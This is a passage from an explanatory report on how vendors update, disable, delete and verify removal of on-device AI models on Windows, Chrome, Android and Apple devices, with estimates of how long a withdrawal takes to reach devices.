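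The articles also give very little detail about what changed. Microsoft describes the August package only as a new release of the component, and *KB5096568*, for Qualcomm PCs, mentions unspecified "improvements". Someone who knows that one version gives dangerous advice can't tell from these notes which later version corrects it.

### About one release a month

Microsoft's list of AI updates for Windows versions 24H2 and 25H2 contains 13 release dates for models between 25 April 2025 and 30 April 2026. The dates span 370 days and are about 31 days apart on average. The shortest gap was 16 days, in January 2026. The longest was 63 days, from 29 September to 1 December 2025, partly because Microsoft had delayed its optional Windows update for November. Intel PCs received a new version of Phi Silica on 11 of the 13 dates, or about every 34 days.

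These are the dates on which Microsoft made the packages available, and PCs may have installed them later.

Microsoft can also update one chip maker's PCs separately. On 13 January 2026, it released a new version of Phi Silica for Intel PCs and no other models. AMD and Qualcomm PCs received a newer version on 29 January, but Intel PCs did not get it until 24 February. The list gives no reason for the 13 January release. Microsoft could use a release like this to fix a fault affecting only Intel PCs without sending gigabytes of data to all the others.

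PCs with version 26H1 usually get each model a month later:

| Release date in 2026 | Phi Silica on 24H2 and 25H2 | Phi Silica on 26H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 1.2602.1451.0 | 1.2601.1273.0 |
| 26 March | 1.2603.373.0 | 1.2602.1451.0 |
| 30 April | 1.2604.515.0 | 1.2603.373.0 |

The gap remained in August, when version 1.2608.951.0 of Image Creation for AMD PCs came out for 24H2 and 25H2 while 26H1 received 1.2607.840.0, according to Microsoft's *KB5124895* (2026). If Microsoft kept to this order, a corrected model would reach 26H1 about 30 to 35 days after 24H2 and 25H2. In an emergency, Microsoft could presumably release it for all three at once, but an announcement that "Windows" has the corrected model might be true of only some PCs.

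### Deleting Image Creation

The first sign that Microsoft would let people delete AI models came in early June 2026, in build 26300.8553, an experimental version of Windows for members of its Insider test programme. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* described a hidden settings page that listed each model's publisher, version, installation date and size. According to TechSpot, Pureinfotech had to enable the page by hand. Only Phi Silica had an Uninstall button. Mynavi News' *Windows 11のAIモデル、削除可能に？* (2026) reported that deleting it would free more than 2.5 GB.

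Brink's *System Uninstall AI Components on Windows 11 PC* tells users to sign in as an administrator, open Settings > System > AI components, choose the component and click Uninstall. Windows completes the removal after a restart. By July, Brink had also found the Uninstall button for Phi Silica in 24H2 and 25H2 builds in Release Preview, the last test stage before general release.

However, Microsoft announced a removal option for a different component. According to Microsoft's *July 28, 2026—KB5101684 (OS Builds 26200.8973 and 26100.8973) Preview* (2026), the update lets people remove the "Image Generation AI component" from supported Copilot+ PCs that have it. Microsoft's other pages call this component Image Creation.

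| Date in 2026 | Windows version | How the removal option arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 24H2 and 25H2 | Optional preview update KB5101684 |
| 11 August | 24H2 and 25H2 | Automatic security update KB5121003 |
| 27 August | 26H1 | Optional preview update KB5120996, in stages |

Notebookcheck's reports differ on how quickly the option reached everybody on 24H2 and 25H2. Its article on the nine components describes the August update as a broad release because the update's notes have no section on gradual rollout. But a separate Notebookcheck article about the update said Microsoft was still turning on new features in stages. An administrator writing instructions for staff in August would have needed to check that the option was there.

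Notebookcheck also correctly reported on 12 August that version 26H1 didn't have the option, but Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120996 (OS Build 28000.2804) Preview* (2026) added it two weeks later. The September security update for 26H1 included the new features from that preview, so by December most Copilot+ PCs with 26H1 should have the option.

Version 26H2, the newest, uses the same base as 24H2 and 25H2. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 26H2 new features, changes, details (thus far)* describes it as a small package that PCs install quickly. The removal option should therefore carry over.

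Image Creation is probably still the only component that ordinary users can remove in December 2026. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 feature history for 2026* covers the updates up to October and mentions no other removable component. Some PCs could have the Phi Silica button, because Brink found it in test builds numbered very close to the July release, but Microsoft hasn't announced it, so companies can't count on having it.

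Notebookcheck suggests that the other components can't be removed because Microsoft doesn't build them as separate packages. But Microsoft's release list shows separate packages for Phi Silica since April 2025, more than a year before Image Creation had any, so that can't be the whole explanation. Notebookcheck also reports that Windows has a specific log entry for attempts to remove a component that isn't removable, which suggests that Windows itself restricts removal. If Microsoft decides which components are removable, it could presumably make Phi Silica removable in an update.

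### Whether a deleted component comes back

Microsoft doesn't document whether the next monthly update reinstalls Image Creation after a user removes it. Microsoft's *KB5124884* (2026), the help article for the August package on AMD PCs, describes the installation as automatic and lists the latest cumulative update as the only requirement. It makes no exception for PCs without the component.

Windows Update might offer the package only to PCs that still have the previous one, KB5121636, in which case the removal would last. Or it might treat a PC without Image Creation as one that hasn't received it yet and install it again, as Chrome does with Gemini Nano when a user deletes the model's folder by hand.

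Windows Update may reinstall an AI component that the user has deleted. The first Image Creation package for version 26H1 replaced no earlier package, so Windows Update can install Image Creation on a PC that has never had a separate package for it. To keep a deleted component from returning, Windows would need to record the user's decision, and Microsoft doesn't describe any such record.

Removing Image Creation reliably frees disk space, but it is uncertain whether the model stays off the PC after the next AI update. An administrator can test this on one PC by removing the component, letting the update install and checking the AI components page again.

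Restoring Windows could also bring the model back. In July 2026, Microsoft introduced Point-in-time restore, which returns a PC to an automatic snapshot of its apps, settings and files. According to Pureinfotech, it's meant for PCs that have become unstable. Microsoft hasn't explained how the feature treats AI components, but an older snapshot might well contain a model that was later deleted, or an earlier version of one that Microsoft later replaced.

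### Turning off features and blocking apps

Several controls in Windows disable AI features. For each one, the last column below separates what Microsoft documents from what seems likely.

| Action | What stops working | What happens to the model files |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Image Creation in Settings | Features that depend on it | Windows deletes them after a restart, as documented |
| Blocking an app under "Text and image generation" | That app's use of local models | They probably stay, since other apps can still use them |
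| Turning off AI in Notepad's settings | Notepad's AI features | They probably stay |
| Setting a policy for Paint | The chosen Paint tool | They probably stay; the policy covers only access to the tool |
| Setting a policy for Click to Do | Click to Do | They probably stay; users can't remove Click to Do |
| Disallowing Recall by policy | Recall | Windows deletes Recall's own files, as documented; shared models may stay |

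The "Text and image generation" page, under Privacy & security in Settings, shows which apps have recently used local models and lets the user block each one. Notebookcheck recommends it because it works on every edition of Windows 11, including Home. It's useful if one app handles confidential text, but blocking apps doesn't free any of the 2.5 GB that Phi Silica takes up. Apps the user installs later could presumably use the model too, unless the user also blocks them.

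Companies can set policies on many PCs at once. Microsoft documents separate policies for three AI tools in Paint: Image Creator, Cocreator and generative fill. Each policy blocks only its own tool. Disabling Image Creator in Paint is therefore different from removing the similarly named Image Creation component, and other programs may have their own ways of generating pictures.

Administrators also have policies for Click to Do, which analyses what is on the screen and suggests actions, and for the AI search in the Settings app. But semantic search (search by meaning) still works in Settings after an administrator turns off the AI assistant there. Notebookcheck found no switch for the Semantic Analysis component and no policy for the AI tools in the Photos app.

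Recall saves pictures of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. It is the exception because its policy, AllowRecallEnablement, can delete the feature from a PC. If an administrator remotely sets the policy to 0, Windows removes Recall's files, deletes any saved pictures and prevents users from turning the feature on. The PC has to restart to finish the removal.

The policy for disallowing Recall is close to what an organisation would need to withdraw a model, because it combines deletion with a block. But Microsoft describes no similar policy for removing Phi Silica or Image Creation, and it doesn't explain whether disallowing Recall also deletes Image Search, Content Extraction or other models that Windows may use elsewhere. Since these components come with the cumulative update, it is safer to assume that they stay installed.

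The policy for uninstalling the Microsoft Copilot app has much narrower conditions. It works only if the PC also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user didn't install the Microsoft Copilot app themselves, and nobody has opened the Microsoft Copilot app for 28 days. The user can reinstall it afterwards. Removing the app doesn't remove Phi Silica, a separate component that other apps can use.

All of these policies require at least the Pro edition. Online guides often tell Home users to create the same settings in the Windows registry, the system's settings database. According to Notebookcheck, this often works, but Microsoft does not document whether the settings take effect on Home.

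### Whether Microsoft could delete a model remotely

Microsoft has three tools that might be used to replace, disable or delete AI components in Windows. Their use for AI models is only partly documented, and the rest is inferred from ordinary Windows updates.

| Tool | Documented for AI models | Inferred from ordinary Windows updates |
|---|---|---|
| A package that replaces an earlier one | Microsoft regularly replaces models this way | Microsoft could send a package with a reduced or empty model |
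| An update that removes a component | Users can remove Image Creation themselves | A Windows update could remove a component without the user's involvement |
| Known Issue Rollback | Nothing | Microsoft could turn off recently changed code that uses a model, leaving the files in place |

Replacement is the most dependable of these methods for a faulty model, because Microsoft already does it nearly every month. If version B of Phi Silica gave dangerous advice, Microsoft could release a corrected version C or re-release version A under a higher version number. It would have to prepare packages for each chip maker and each supported line of Windows. The new package would presumably overwrite or remove the old weights eventually, but Microsoft gives no deadline.

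Microsoft could also send a package with almost nothing in it. Windows features and other companies' apps would then have to work without Phi Silica, which Microsoft offers to developers as part of Windows. No published Phi Silica update has done this.

Windows updates sometimes remove features. The security update of 11 August 2026 removed Drop Tray, a file-sharing tool, from version 26H1, according to Microsoft's *August 11, 2026—KB5121000 (OS Build 28000.2704)* (2026). Microsoft added the removal to the release notes six days later. In October, it removed PC-to-PC Migration, which let people transfer files to a new computer during setup.

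Neither case involved a model, and neither set of notes lists the files removed from the disk. Both cases show that Microsoft can withdraw part of Windows through an automatic update without asking each user. Windows now also includes the code for deleting Image Creation. A future update could probably run it automatically, but Microsoft hasn't announced a plan to do so.

The delay in the Drop Tray notes also matters for anyone monitoring a withdrawal, because an update may affect a model that the release notes don't mention on the first day.

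### Known Issue Rollback

Known Issue Rollback lets Microsoft undo a faulty change to Windows from its servers, without uninstalling the rest of the update. When Microsoft's developers change a piece of code, they often keep the old version too, and a setting on the PC determines which version runs. If the new code causes problems, Microsoft changes the setting and Windows goes back to the old code.

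Microsoft says home PCs receive the new setting through Windows Update within 24 hours and may need to restart. If a company manages its PCs' updates, an administrator has to install a policy file from Microsoft and then restart the PCs. A company that didn't notice the announcement could keep running the faulty code long after home users had stopped.

*Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021) describes an optional Windows 10 update that, in April 2020, stopped some games from recognising content that players had bought. On 27 April, when just over 110,000 PCs had the update, Microsoft's social media team noticed a pattern in about a dozen posts.

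By 29 April the number of PCs had reached 170,000, and Microsoft had found the faulty change. It decided to roll it back at 7:40 that evening and had begun sending the rollback by 10:00. The rollback setting had reached 145 million PCs by 6:00 the next evening and 236 million by 3 May.

Nearly all of the 236 million PCs had never had the problem, because only about 170,000 of them (less than 0.1%) had installed the faulty update when Microsoft found the cause. Microsoft sent the setting to the others so that the faulty code would already be off when the update reached them. The figures are good evidence that Microsoft can deliver a small setting to a very large number of PCs in a day, but they don't measure how fast it could replace a 2.5 GB model. Vernon also doesn't separately count the PCs that had restarted.

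For AI models, the most promising use of a rollback would be to switch off a new feature that calls a faulty model. Suppose Microsoft gave a Windows program a button that summarises documents with Phi Silica, and kept the old code without the button. If the summaries turned out to be dangerous, a rollback could hide the button within about a day. Phi Silica would remain on the disk, and other apps could still use it.

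A rollback would help less with a feature that has used Phi Silica for years. The old code might call the same model, or Microsoft might have already deleted it. Going back to an earlier version of the model would require both sets of weights on the PC, and Microsoft doesn't describe a way of keeping both. Vernon says rollback settings last a few months at most, because Microsoft expects to release a proper fix by then.

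Microsoft doesn't use Known Issue Rollback for security fixes, because undoing a fix would restore the vulnerability. If a security fix to the software around a model broke a feature, Microsoft would need another way to repair the feature. PCs with Windows Update turned off don't receive rollbacks, as Microsoft's engineers confirmed in reply to a reader.

An ordinary repair can take four weeks, as a fault in August 2026 showed. After the security updates of 11 August, Microsoft Teams and the new Outlook failed to open on some Arm PCs. Microsoft listed the problem on 3 September and told users to install a newer Auto Super Resolution package from the Microsoft Store. It fixed the fault in Windows itself with the updates of 8 September.

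## Estimating how long a withdrawal takes

None of the three vendors has published how long it takes to withdraw an on-device model. An outsider can still estimate the delay for one device by splitting it into parts, because vendors document some parts and researchers have measured others.

### The delay as a sum

For one device, the time from the discovery of a fault until the device stops using the faulty model is roughly:

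T = preparation + staged rollout + check-in + conditions + transfer + installation

| Term | What the device is waiting for | Replacement | Server-side switch | Deletion instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The vendor finds the fault and prepares the change | Days or weeks | Hours or days | Hours or days, if the device already has the code to delete the model |
| Staged rollout | Its group's turn | Usually | Optional | Optional |
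| Check-in | Its next request to the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions | Wi-Fi, power, idle time or a restart | Any of these | Often a restart | Perhaps a restart |
| Transfer | The download | Gigabytes | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Installation | Unpacking and checking the files | Minutes | Nothing | Deleting the files |

The last column is partly hypothetical, since no vendor documents a remote deletion command for its main language model.

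The average total delay is the sum of the average delays for each term, but the slowest cases can't be added this way. Suppose one laptop in ten waits three days for Wi-Fi, one in ten waits three days for a restart, and the others don't wait. Between zero and one in ten laptops could wait six days, depending on how many are slow both times.

### Preparation and staged rollout

Preparation is shortest when the vendor only has to change a setting. In its April 2020 rollback, Microsoft took 2 hours and 20 minutes from the decision to the first changes on PCs. Repairing a full system release takes longer. Microsoft paused the October 2018 Update of Windows 10 to investigate a fault and released it again on 13 November, according to its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018).

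How long it takes to withdraw a model depends largely on whether the vendor has a good earlier version to send out again. Otherwise, retraining the model and then its adapters could take weeks. If the withdrawal needs new browser code, it may also have to wait for a release date. Google is moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle but keeping an eight-week cycle for companies on its Extended Stable channel. The average wait for the next scheduled version would be one week on the two-week cycle and four weeks on the eight-week cycle, though Google could release an urgent fix sooner.

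A staged rollout limits how many people a faulty release can harm. Google usually releases Chrome for Windows and Mac to 5% of users, then 15%, 50% and 100%. The first step can be smaller, and one early Chromium release had reached only 0.25% of Chrome users, according to a post on the forum of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android.

Those steps are for the browser itself. Suppose Google also used the four desktop steps for a corrected Gemini Nano and spent two days on each of the first three. The first 5% of computers would not wait, the next 10% would wait two days, the next 35% four days and the remaining half six days. The average wait would be 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.50 × 6 = 4.6 days.

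Apple's system updates take longer. In a reply to a customer published by 9to5Mac (2022), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the company first offers an iOS update to people who look for it in Settings. After receiving feedback, it starts sending the update to phones with automatic updates one to four weeks later. An iPhone owner who relies on automatic updates could therefore keep a faulty model for a month after Apple releases the correction.

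A vendor can halt a rollout after finding a fault, but this protects only the devices that don't have the release yet. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* says that Android users who already have the halted version will stay on it. If a faulty version had reached 10% of 100 million phones, halting it would protect 90 million, and the other 10 million would still need a replacement version. Developers once had no official way to halt a release that had gone to 100% of users, and some apparently stopped at 99.9% so that they could still halt it. According to Android Authority, Google has since announced a way to stop fully rolled-out releases from reaching new users.

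If a company removes one of its managed PCs from a rollout, Windows Update tries to retract the offered update, but Microsoft says it can't do so once the PC has started processing the update. Microsoft can also place a safeguard hold, which pauses an update on PCs that are likely to have trouble with it. If the update contains the corrected model, those PCs keep the faulty one for longer.

A vendor in a hurry can shorten or skip the stages, but this risks sending a second fault to every device at once. It is safer to turn off the affected feature everywhere with a server-side switch and then replace the model in stages. People lose the feature for a while but don't get dangerous answers. This works only if the switch leaves model downloads running, and Chrome's main flag for Gemini Nano may stop them.

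### Waiting for the next check-in

If a device checks for updates every I hours and the vendor publishes a change at a random moment, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be any length from zero to I hours, so it averages I/2 hours.

| Channel | Interval between checks | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's feature flags | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Chrome's component updater | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
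| Microsoft Intune, for managed devices | About 8 hours | About 4 hours |
| Windows Update | About 22 hours | About 11 hours |
| Google Play | About 24 hours | About 12 hours |

The five-hour figure comes from the component updater's default settings in Chromium (2014). It should also apply to Gemini Nano in a browser that stays open, although the only check for the base model that Google's documentation mentions happens when the browser starts. The Windows interval is from Microsoft's *Manage the update experience for devices*, and the Google Play interval is from Google's *Update apps*.

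Windows Update checks at random intervals so that PCs don't overload its servers by all checking at once. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) studied Windows Update when PCs checked every 18 to 22 hours, with all intervals in that range equally likely. The randomness hardly changes the average wait for a new update, which works out at 10.03 hours, compared with exactly 10 hours for a fixed interval of 20 hours.

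The I/2 rule holds only for devices that are always on, which Gkantsidis and colleagues estimated made up about 20% of the population. The others can't check until somebody turns them on, but they then check quickly. Chrome's component updater makes its first check a minute after the browser starts. A PC that has missed its daily scan can make one shortly after it boots, as a program manager explained in a discussion hosted by Microsoft (2022). If a vendor publishes a fix at 6 p.m. on a Friday, an office PC that is off until 9 a.m. on Monday waits 63 hours, however often it checks while it is on.

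Companies can shorten the wait on devices they manage. When an administrator changes a setting in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, Microsoft sends a push notification that prompts online devices to check in. Offline devices get the change at their next check-in. Microsoft also uses push notifications to speed up urgent Windows updates, but if a company's firewall blocks the notifications, PCs may have to wait for their next daily check.

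### Waiting for the right conditions

After Google Play finds an update for an app on a managed phone, it normally waits until the phone is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and the app is closed. For many people that means overnight. Samsung's *How long does mgp auto update take* (2023) says the whole process can take three to four days.

Google also has a high-priority mode for urgent app updates. An administrator who tested it without a staged rollout reported that phones took around ten hours on average to update, in *High Priority mode takes 10 hours to update apps on devices*, a post on a forum for Android administrators. This is one company's test, but ten hours is slow for withdrawing a dangerous model. These rules and tests concern apps, so they apply most directly to a withdrawal through an app update. AICore's background model downloads may follow different rules.

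Redmond Magazine's *Windows Devices Need 2 Hours of Continuous Connectivity for Update Compliance* (2022) reports Microsoft's finding that a Windows PC needs at least two continuous hours online, and six hours in total after a release, to update reliably. A PC that is online for one hour each evening would reach six hours on the sixth day but never two hours in a row, so it may still update, but less reliably.

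Waiting for a restart can take longer than any of this, because a changed Chrome flag takes effect only at the next launch and Windows users can postpone the restart that finishes installing a new version.

### Transferring 4 GB, once and 100 million times

Four gigabytes is 32,000 megabits. A connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) transfers this in a little over 5 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s it takes 53 minutes, and at 2 Mbit/s almost four and a half hours. These are minimum times, because they assume that nothing else is using the connection and that the vendor's servers can keep up.

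The servers have the harder task. Sending 4 GB to each of 100 million devices means sending 400 petabytes, or 400 million gigabytes. Spread evenly over a day, the traffic is:

3.2 × 10¹⁸ bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 37 terabits per second (Tbit/s)

DE-CIX (2026), which runs more than 60 exchanges where internet networks pass traffic to one another, reported record traffic during a World Cup match on 7 July 2026. Its Frankfurt exchange, the largest in Europe, peaked at 19.6 Tbit/s, and all its exchanges together peaked at 29.5 Tbit/s. To replace the model in one day, the vendor would have to send data at nearly twice Frankfurt's peak rate for 24 hours.

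This traffic is heavy but not impossible. Before Windows 10's release in 2015, the industry blogger Dan Rayburn claimed that Microsoft had reserved up to 40 Tbit/s of capacity from companies that distribute files for others, according to Windows Central's *Relax*. Large vendors also store copies of popular files inside internet providers' networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange. Gkantsidis and colleagues counted about 19,000 separate networks among Windows Update's users. If each network stored one copy of a 4 GB model, the vendor's central servers would send only 76 terabytes, but every device would still have to download 4 GB from the nearest copy.

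Devices could also send the file to each other. In a simulation by Gkantsidis and colleagues, this cut the load on the central servers by more than 90% if each PC uploaded as much as it had downloaded. If PCs disconnected as soon as they had the file, the load fell by only about 20%, roughly the same saving as from the caches already in use. Sharing a 4 GB model would require a lot of uploading from home connections, which often upload more slowly than they download.

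The simplest way to reduce the traffic rate is to spread the replacement over a longer period. Over a week, the same replacement averages 5.3 Tbit/s, so a staged rollout also protects the vendor's network.

A deletion instruction is small enough to avoid the bandwidth problem. At 4 kilobytes (an assumed size), it is a million times smaller than the model. Sending it to 100 million devices takes 400 gigabytes, or an average of 37 Mbit/s over a day, which is less than many home connections can carry. The devices already contact the server for regular checks, and Windows Update was handling about 300 million checks a day in 2006.

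### The last few per cent

The average delay doesn't show when the last devices will stop using a model. A simple estimate assumes that each device has the same probability p of coming online each day, independently of other days. After n days, the share of devices that haven't been online is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.8, that leaves 20% after one day, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. Out of 100 million devices, the expected number left after twelve days is below one.

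Real devices differ, and this greatly changes the result. The table shows how many devices out of 100 million are still unreached. All the probabilities are assumptions.

| Days | Every device has p = 0.8 | The same, but 2% never reconnect | 80% have p = 0.95 and 20% have p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 21.6 million | 20 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 5.9 million | 13 million |
| 3 | 800,000 | 2.8 million | 10.3 million |
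| 7 | 1,280 | 2 million | 4.2 million |
| 30 | 0 | 2 million | 25,000 |

With 2% that never reconnect, the share left is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2ⁿ, which never falls below 2%. In the last column, rarely used devices are nearly all of those left after the first few days. The first and last columns are identical on day one, so knowing that a vendor reached 80% of devices in a day doesn't help predict how many will be left in the second week.

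Measurements show the same pattern. Over three days in January 2006, Gkantsidis and colleagues saw about 117 million new internet addresses contact Windows Update on the first day, 22 million on the second and 11 million on the third. The first day accounted for 78% of the three-day total. If p had stayed at 0.78, fewer than 6 million new addresses would have appeared on the third day. The counts are rough because many PCs can share one address and a laptop gets new addresses as it moves between networks.

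App updates can take far longer. Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020), in *Who's left behind?*, identified app versions in requests to a large content network between 2016 and 2020. One version of Chrome for Android reached half of the browser's requests in 8 days. Under the simple formula, half of the remaining users would have moved to that version or a newer one in the next 8 days, giving 75% after 16 days and 90% after 27. It took 81 days to reach 75% and 423 days to reach 90%. Shares of requests only approximate shares of devices, and automatic updates may have improved since, but these caveats probably don't account for such a large gap.

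Update speed also depends on the platform. The median app took 4 days to reach 75% on Apple's phones and 38 days on Android, according to Rula and colleagues. On PlayStation 4, about 65% of applications reached 90% within a day. Many online games on the console won't run without the latest version, so players have a reason to update. An AI feature that wouldn't start with a withdrawn model would give users a similar reason, if its developer had built in the check beforehand.

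Some devices are online every day and still don't receive the change. Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) explains that Chrome's remote flags don't reach every user, partly because some companies block them. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* advises against blocking them, since this can delay critical security fixes.

If a feature is on by default in Chrome's code, computers that block remote flags will keep it on after Google turns it off for everyone else. This applies to Chrome's main flag for Gemini Nano. Background downloading needs a remote flag to start, so computers that block those flags shouldn't do it. Google writes that features it enables remotely can be turned off for "absolutely all users", but a computer that never reconnects would presumably keep its last settings for some time.

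### Timings for each route

These estimates for an ordinary device use Chrome's intervals for the first two routes and Apple's rollout period for the third. They combine documented figures with assumptions, so they are not forecasts for any particular vendor.

| Term | Server-side switch | Component update, 4 GB | Full system update, 8 GB (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2 hours 20 minutes (Microsoft in 2020, after finding the fault) | 7 days (assumed) | 21 days (assumed) |
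| Staged rollout | None (assumed) | 4.6 days (from the assumed stages above) | 17.5 days (midpoint of one to four weeks) |
| Check-in | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 12 hours (assumed daily check) |
| Conditions | 1 day until a restart (assumed) | 1 day until an unmetered connection (assumed) | 3 days until a restart (assumed) |
| Transfer at 10 Mbit/s (assumed) | Under a second | 53 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
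| Installation | None | 6 minutes (from Hanff's log of one Mac) | 30 minutes (assumed) |
| **Total** | **About 27 hours** | **About 13 days** | **About 6 weeks** |

Changing the assumptions gives a range for each route:

| Route | Fastest | Ordinary | Slowest device that still gets the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side switch | About 1 hour: 1 hour of preparation and an immediate restart (both assumed) | About 27 hours | About 23 days: 2 days of preparation and a browser left open for 3 weeks (both assumed) |
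| Component update | About 1 day: 1 day to re-release a good version, no stages and 100 Mbit/s (all assumed) | About 13 days | About 4 months: 30 days of preparation, 6 of staging and 90 on metered connections (all assumed) |
| Full system update | About 1 week: 7 days of preparation, 100 Mbit/s and an owner who installs it at once (all assumed) | About 6 weeks | About 9 months: 60 days of preparation (assumed), 28 of staging (Apple's upper figure) and 180 of postponing (assumed) |

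In the ordinary component update, preparation and staging take 11.6 of the 13 days. A connection ten times faster would save 48 minutes, while having a tested earlier version ready could save most of a week. Someone judging a vendor's promise to replace a model quickly should therefore ask about tested earlier versions and rollout stages before download speeds.

On Android, deleting the weights would take three days longer than these times, because the system keeps the old model for that long. None of the three routes covers a device that never reconnects. Such a device will stop using the model only if its software already has a time limit, such as the validity period Google can set for Chrome's smaller models.

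## Checking that a model has gone

An estimate of how long a withdrawal should take doesn't show that it worked. On a single device, that takes four checks, in this order:

1. Read the version that the system reports.
2. Look for the model's files on the disk.
3. Send the model a test request with the network off.
4. Restart the device, let it go through an update cycle and repeat the first three checks.

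It's worth doing the first three before the removal too. If a feature never worked offline, its failure offline afterwards means nothing.

| Platform | Where to look | What it fails to show | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | chrome://on-device-internals, Model Status tab | Copies in other users' accounts or in test versions of Chrome | After a restart and two days' use |
| Android | AICore's storage in the phone's app settings | Which versions take up the space | More than three days after a model update |
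| iPhone and Mac | The iOS or macOS line in the storage settings | Which models are there, and in which version | After a restart, and again after the next system update |
| Windows | Update history, and the AI components page in Settings | Whether an earlier version's files are gone | After the history lists a newer AI release |

### The version that the system reports

Chrome's other internal page, chrome://components, can omit a model that is present or list one that is missing. Leung was using Gemini Nano but couldn't find it there. *Optimization Guide On Device Model* (Dotun, 2025) describes a computer that had failed to download the model but still listed the component as version 0.0.0.0.

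The on-device-internals page also has an event log that the user can save as a file, according to Google's *Debug Gemini Nano* (2025). A Google engineer told Ellis (2025) in a discussion group that Chrome replaces the model without notifying the user, so anyone keeping the file as evidence should note the date and time.

On Windows, the AI components page is a better check than the update history because it lists what is on the PC now. Windows Latest reports that the page is empty on older PCs, so an empty page doesn't necessarily mean that somebody has removed a model. The owner can also compare the AI packages in the update history with Microsoft's list of releases, but the history records installations, and an entry may well stay there after somebody removes the component.

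On Apple devices, the system version is the best available substitute for a model version. Some Android phones have a "Manage AI models" page in the AICore app, but Google documents it only as part of the developer preview, which not every phone supports.

### Files on the disk

Chrome stores Gemini Nano in a folder belonging to one user, so deleting it from one account leaves any copies in other accounts in place. In *Checking storage use*, Camden (2025) asked where the files were, and a Google engineer suggested searching the browser's folder for anything over 1 GB, because part of the path changes between versions. The search has to cover every account and every installed edition of Chrome. The engineer also pointed to a separate folder for translation models, so some AI files can remain after Gemini Nano is gone.

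Apple's storage settings show one combined size for many files. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of Apple's models, counts 320 model files in 54 groups on one device running iOS 26.1. A 2 GB drop in the combined size wouldn't show the owner which files have gone.

The storage figure can also disappear while the models stay. In the first test version of macOS 15.4, the Apple Intelligence entry disappeared from the storage settings, according to heise online's *Apple Intelligence*. The entry returned in the fourth test version, where it could show more than 10 GB.

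Turning a feature off often leaves its files behind. heise online's *Gigabytes for AI* describes a test Mac on which the models took up almost 4.8 GB. After the tester switched Apple Intelligence off, the total for macOS initially stayed at just under 20 GB. Svetlin, a MacRumors forum user, still found about 9 GB of model files on an early version of iOS 27 with Siri turned off.

On a Mac, the sealed disk images that hold the models don't appear in the usual list of mounted volumes, but macOS records each image's name and a file number in the startup log when it loads the image. The Eclectic Light Company used that number to find the image's location. If a name is missing from the log after a restart, macOS has probably stopped loading that image, but the file may still be on the disk, so somebody has to look for it.

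On Android, AICore's storage total includes any old version that the phone is keeping for a rollback. If the total is high in the first three days after an update, the old weights may still be on the phone even if the replacement succeeded.

### A test request with the network off

A feature can keep working after its local model has gone if it switches to a model in a data centre. Apple lists Siri AI, Image Playground and some photo-editing tools among the features that rely on server models, so Image Playground might still make pictures on a Mac that no longer has an image model. Android apps that use Firebase's hybrid option can also switch to a cloud model.

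Disconnecting the device rules this out and also stops the test from downloading the model again. In Camden's thread, a developer who had deleted Chrome's model folder saw the status "downloadable", which suggested the model was gone, but calling the summariser apparently started a new download. A tester should open the test page, disconnect, and then make the call.

Apple says macOS 27 includes a command-line tool, fm, that can send a prompt to the on-device model. It can also switch to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for larger AI requests, so the tester has to select the local model. The Eclectic Light Company recommends checking past requests in Apple Intelligence Reports, a detailed record of the Mac's AI activity, and offers a free app for reading them.

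On a phone in the developer preview, the AICore app has a tab for trying out prompts. The first answer can take up to a minute while the model loads, so a tester who gives up too soon may wrongly conclude that the model has gone. A BUSY error can mean that another feature is using the model, so it isn't evidence of removal either.

On Windows, if an app first appears on the "Text and image generation" page after a model's removal, a local model is still running somewhere on the PC. An error message is weaker evidence of whether a model has gone. Notebookcheck reports that when an administrator switches off Click to Do, its menu entries can remain and produce an error, even though Windows hasn't removed the feature.

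### A second look

The fourth check is for models that return. On Hanff's Mac, Gemini Nano arrived the day after the new Chrome profile was set up, so two days of normal use is a reasonable minimum wait for Chrome. On Windows, waiting for a newer AI release is better than waiting a fixed number of days, because a removed component may return with the next release and the gaps between releases vary.

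This check matters most after a removal the vendor doesn't support. In October 2026, a news item alongside MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) described RemoveMacAI, an open-source tool for macOS 27. It disables Apple Intelligence, deletes the models and blocks new downloads. Some users recovered more than 12 GB of storage. Apple could undo any of these changes with a system update, perhaps unintentionally.

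Pixel phones can log network requests made through Private Compute Services, the app that makes AICore's connections. The log is off by default, so the owner has to turn it on before the test period. An entry for a model download would be evidence that one took place. An empty log is only weak evidence that none did, because Google's *Check your Android System Intelligence network data usage* describes the log for another set of features and doesn't mention AICore.

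### Counting many devices

A vendor can't inspect a hundred million disks, so it has to rely on the version numbers that devices send when they check for updates and on usage reports, which only some devices send.

Suppose 100 million devices had version A of a model. A month after the vendor releases version B, 95 million have reported B, 1 million still report A, and 4 million haven't been in contact. If those 4 million are all in landfills, 1 million copies of A remain in use, but if they are all in drawers with A still on them, 5 million copies remain. The vendor could truthfully announce that 99% of the devices it heard from have B, or that 95% of all the devices do.

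The check-in data can't show which of the 4 million still exist, because a crushed phone and a switched-off phone both send nothing. A vendor can compare the number of silent devices with the number that normally drop out in a month, which gives a rough estimate for the whole group but doesn't identify any device. Under an anonymous protocol such as Chrome's, the vendor also has no list of owners to contact. A reinstalled browser can look like a new one, while the old installation seems to fall silent.

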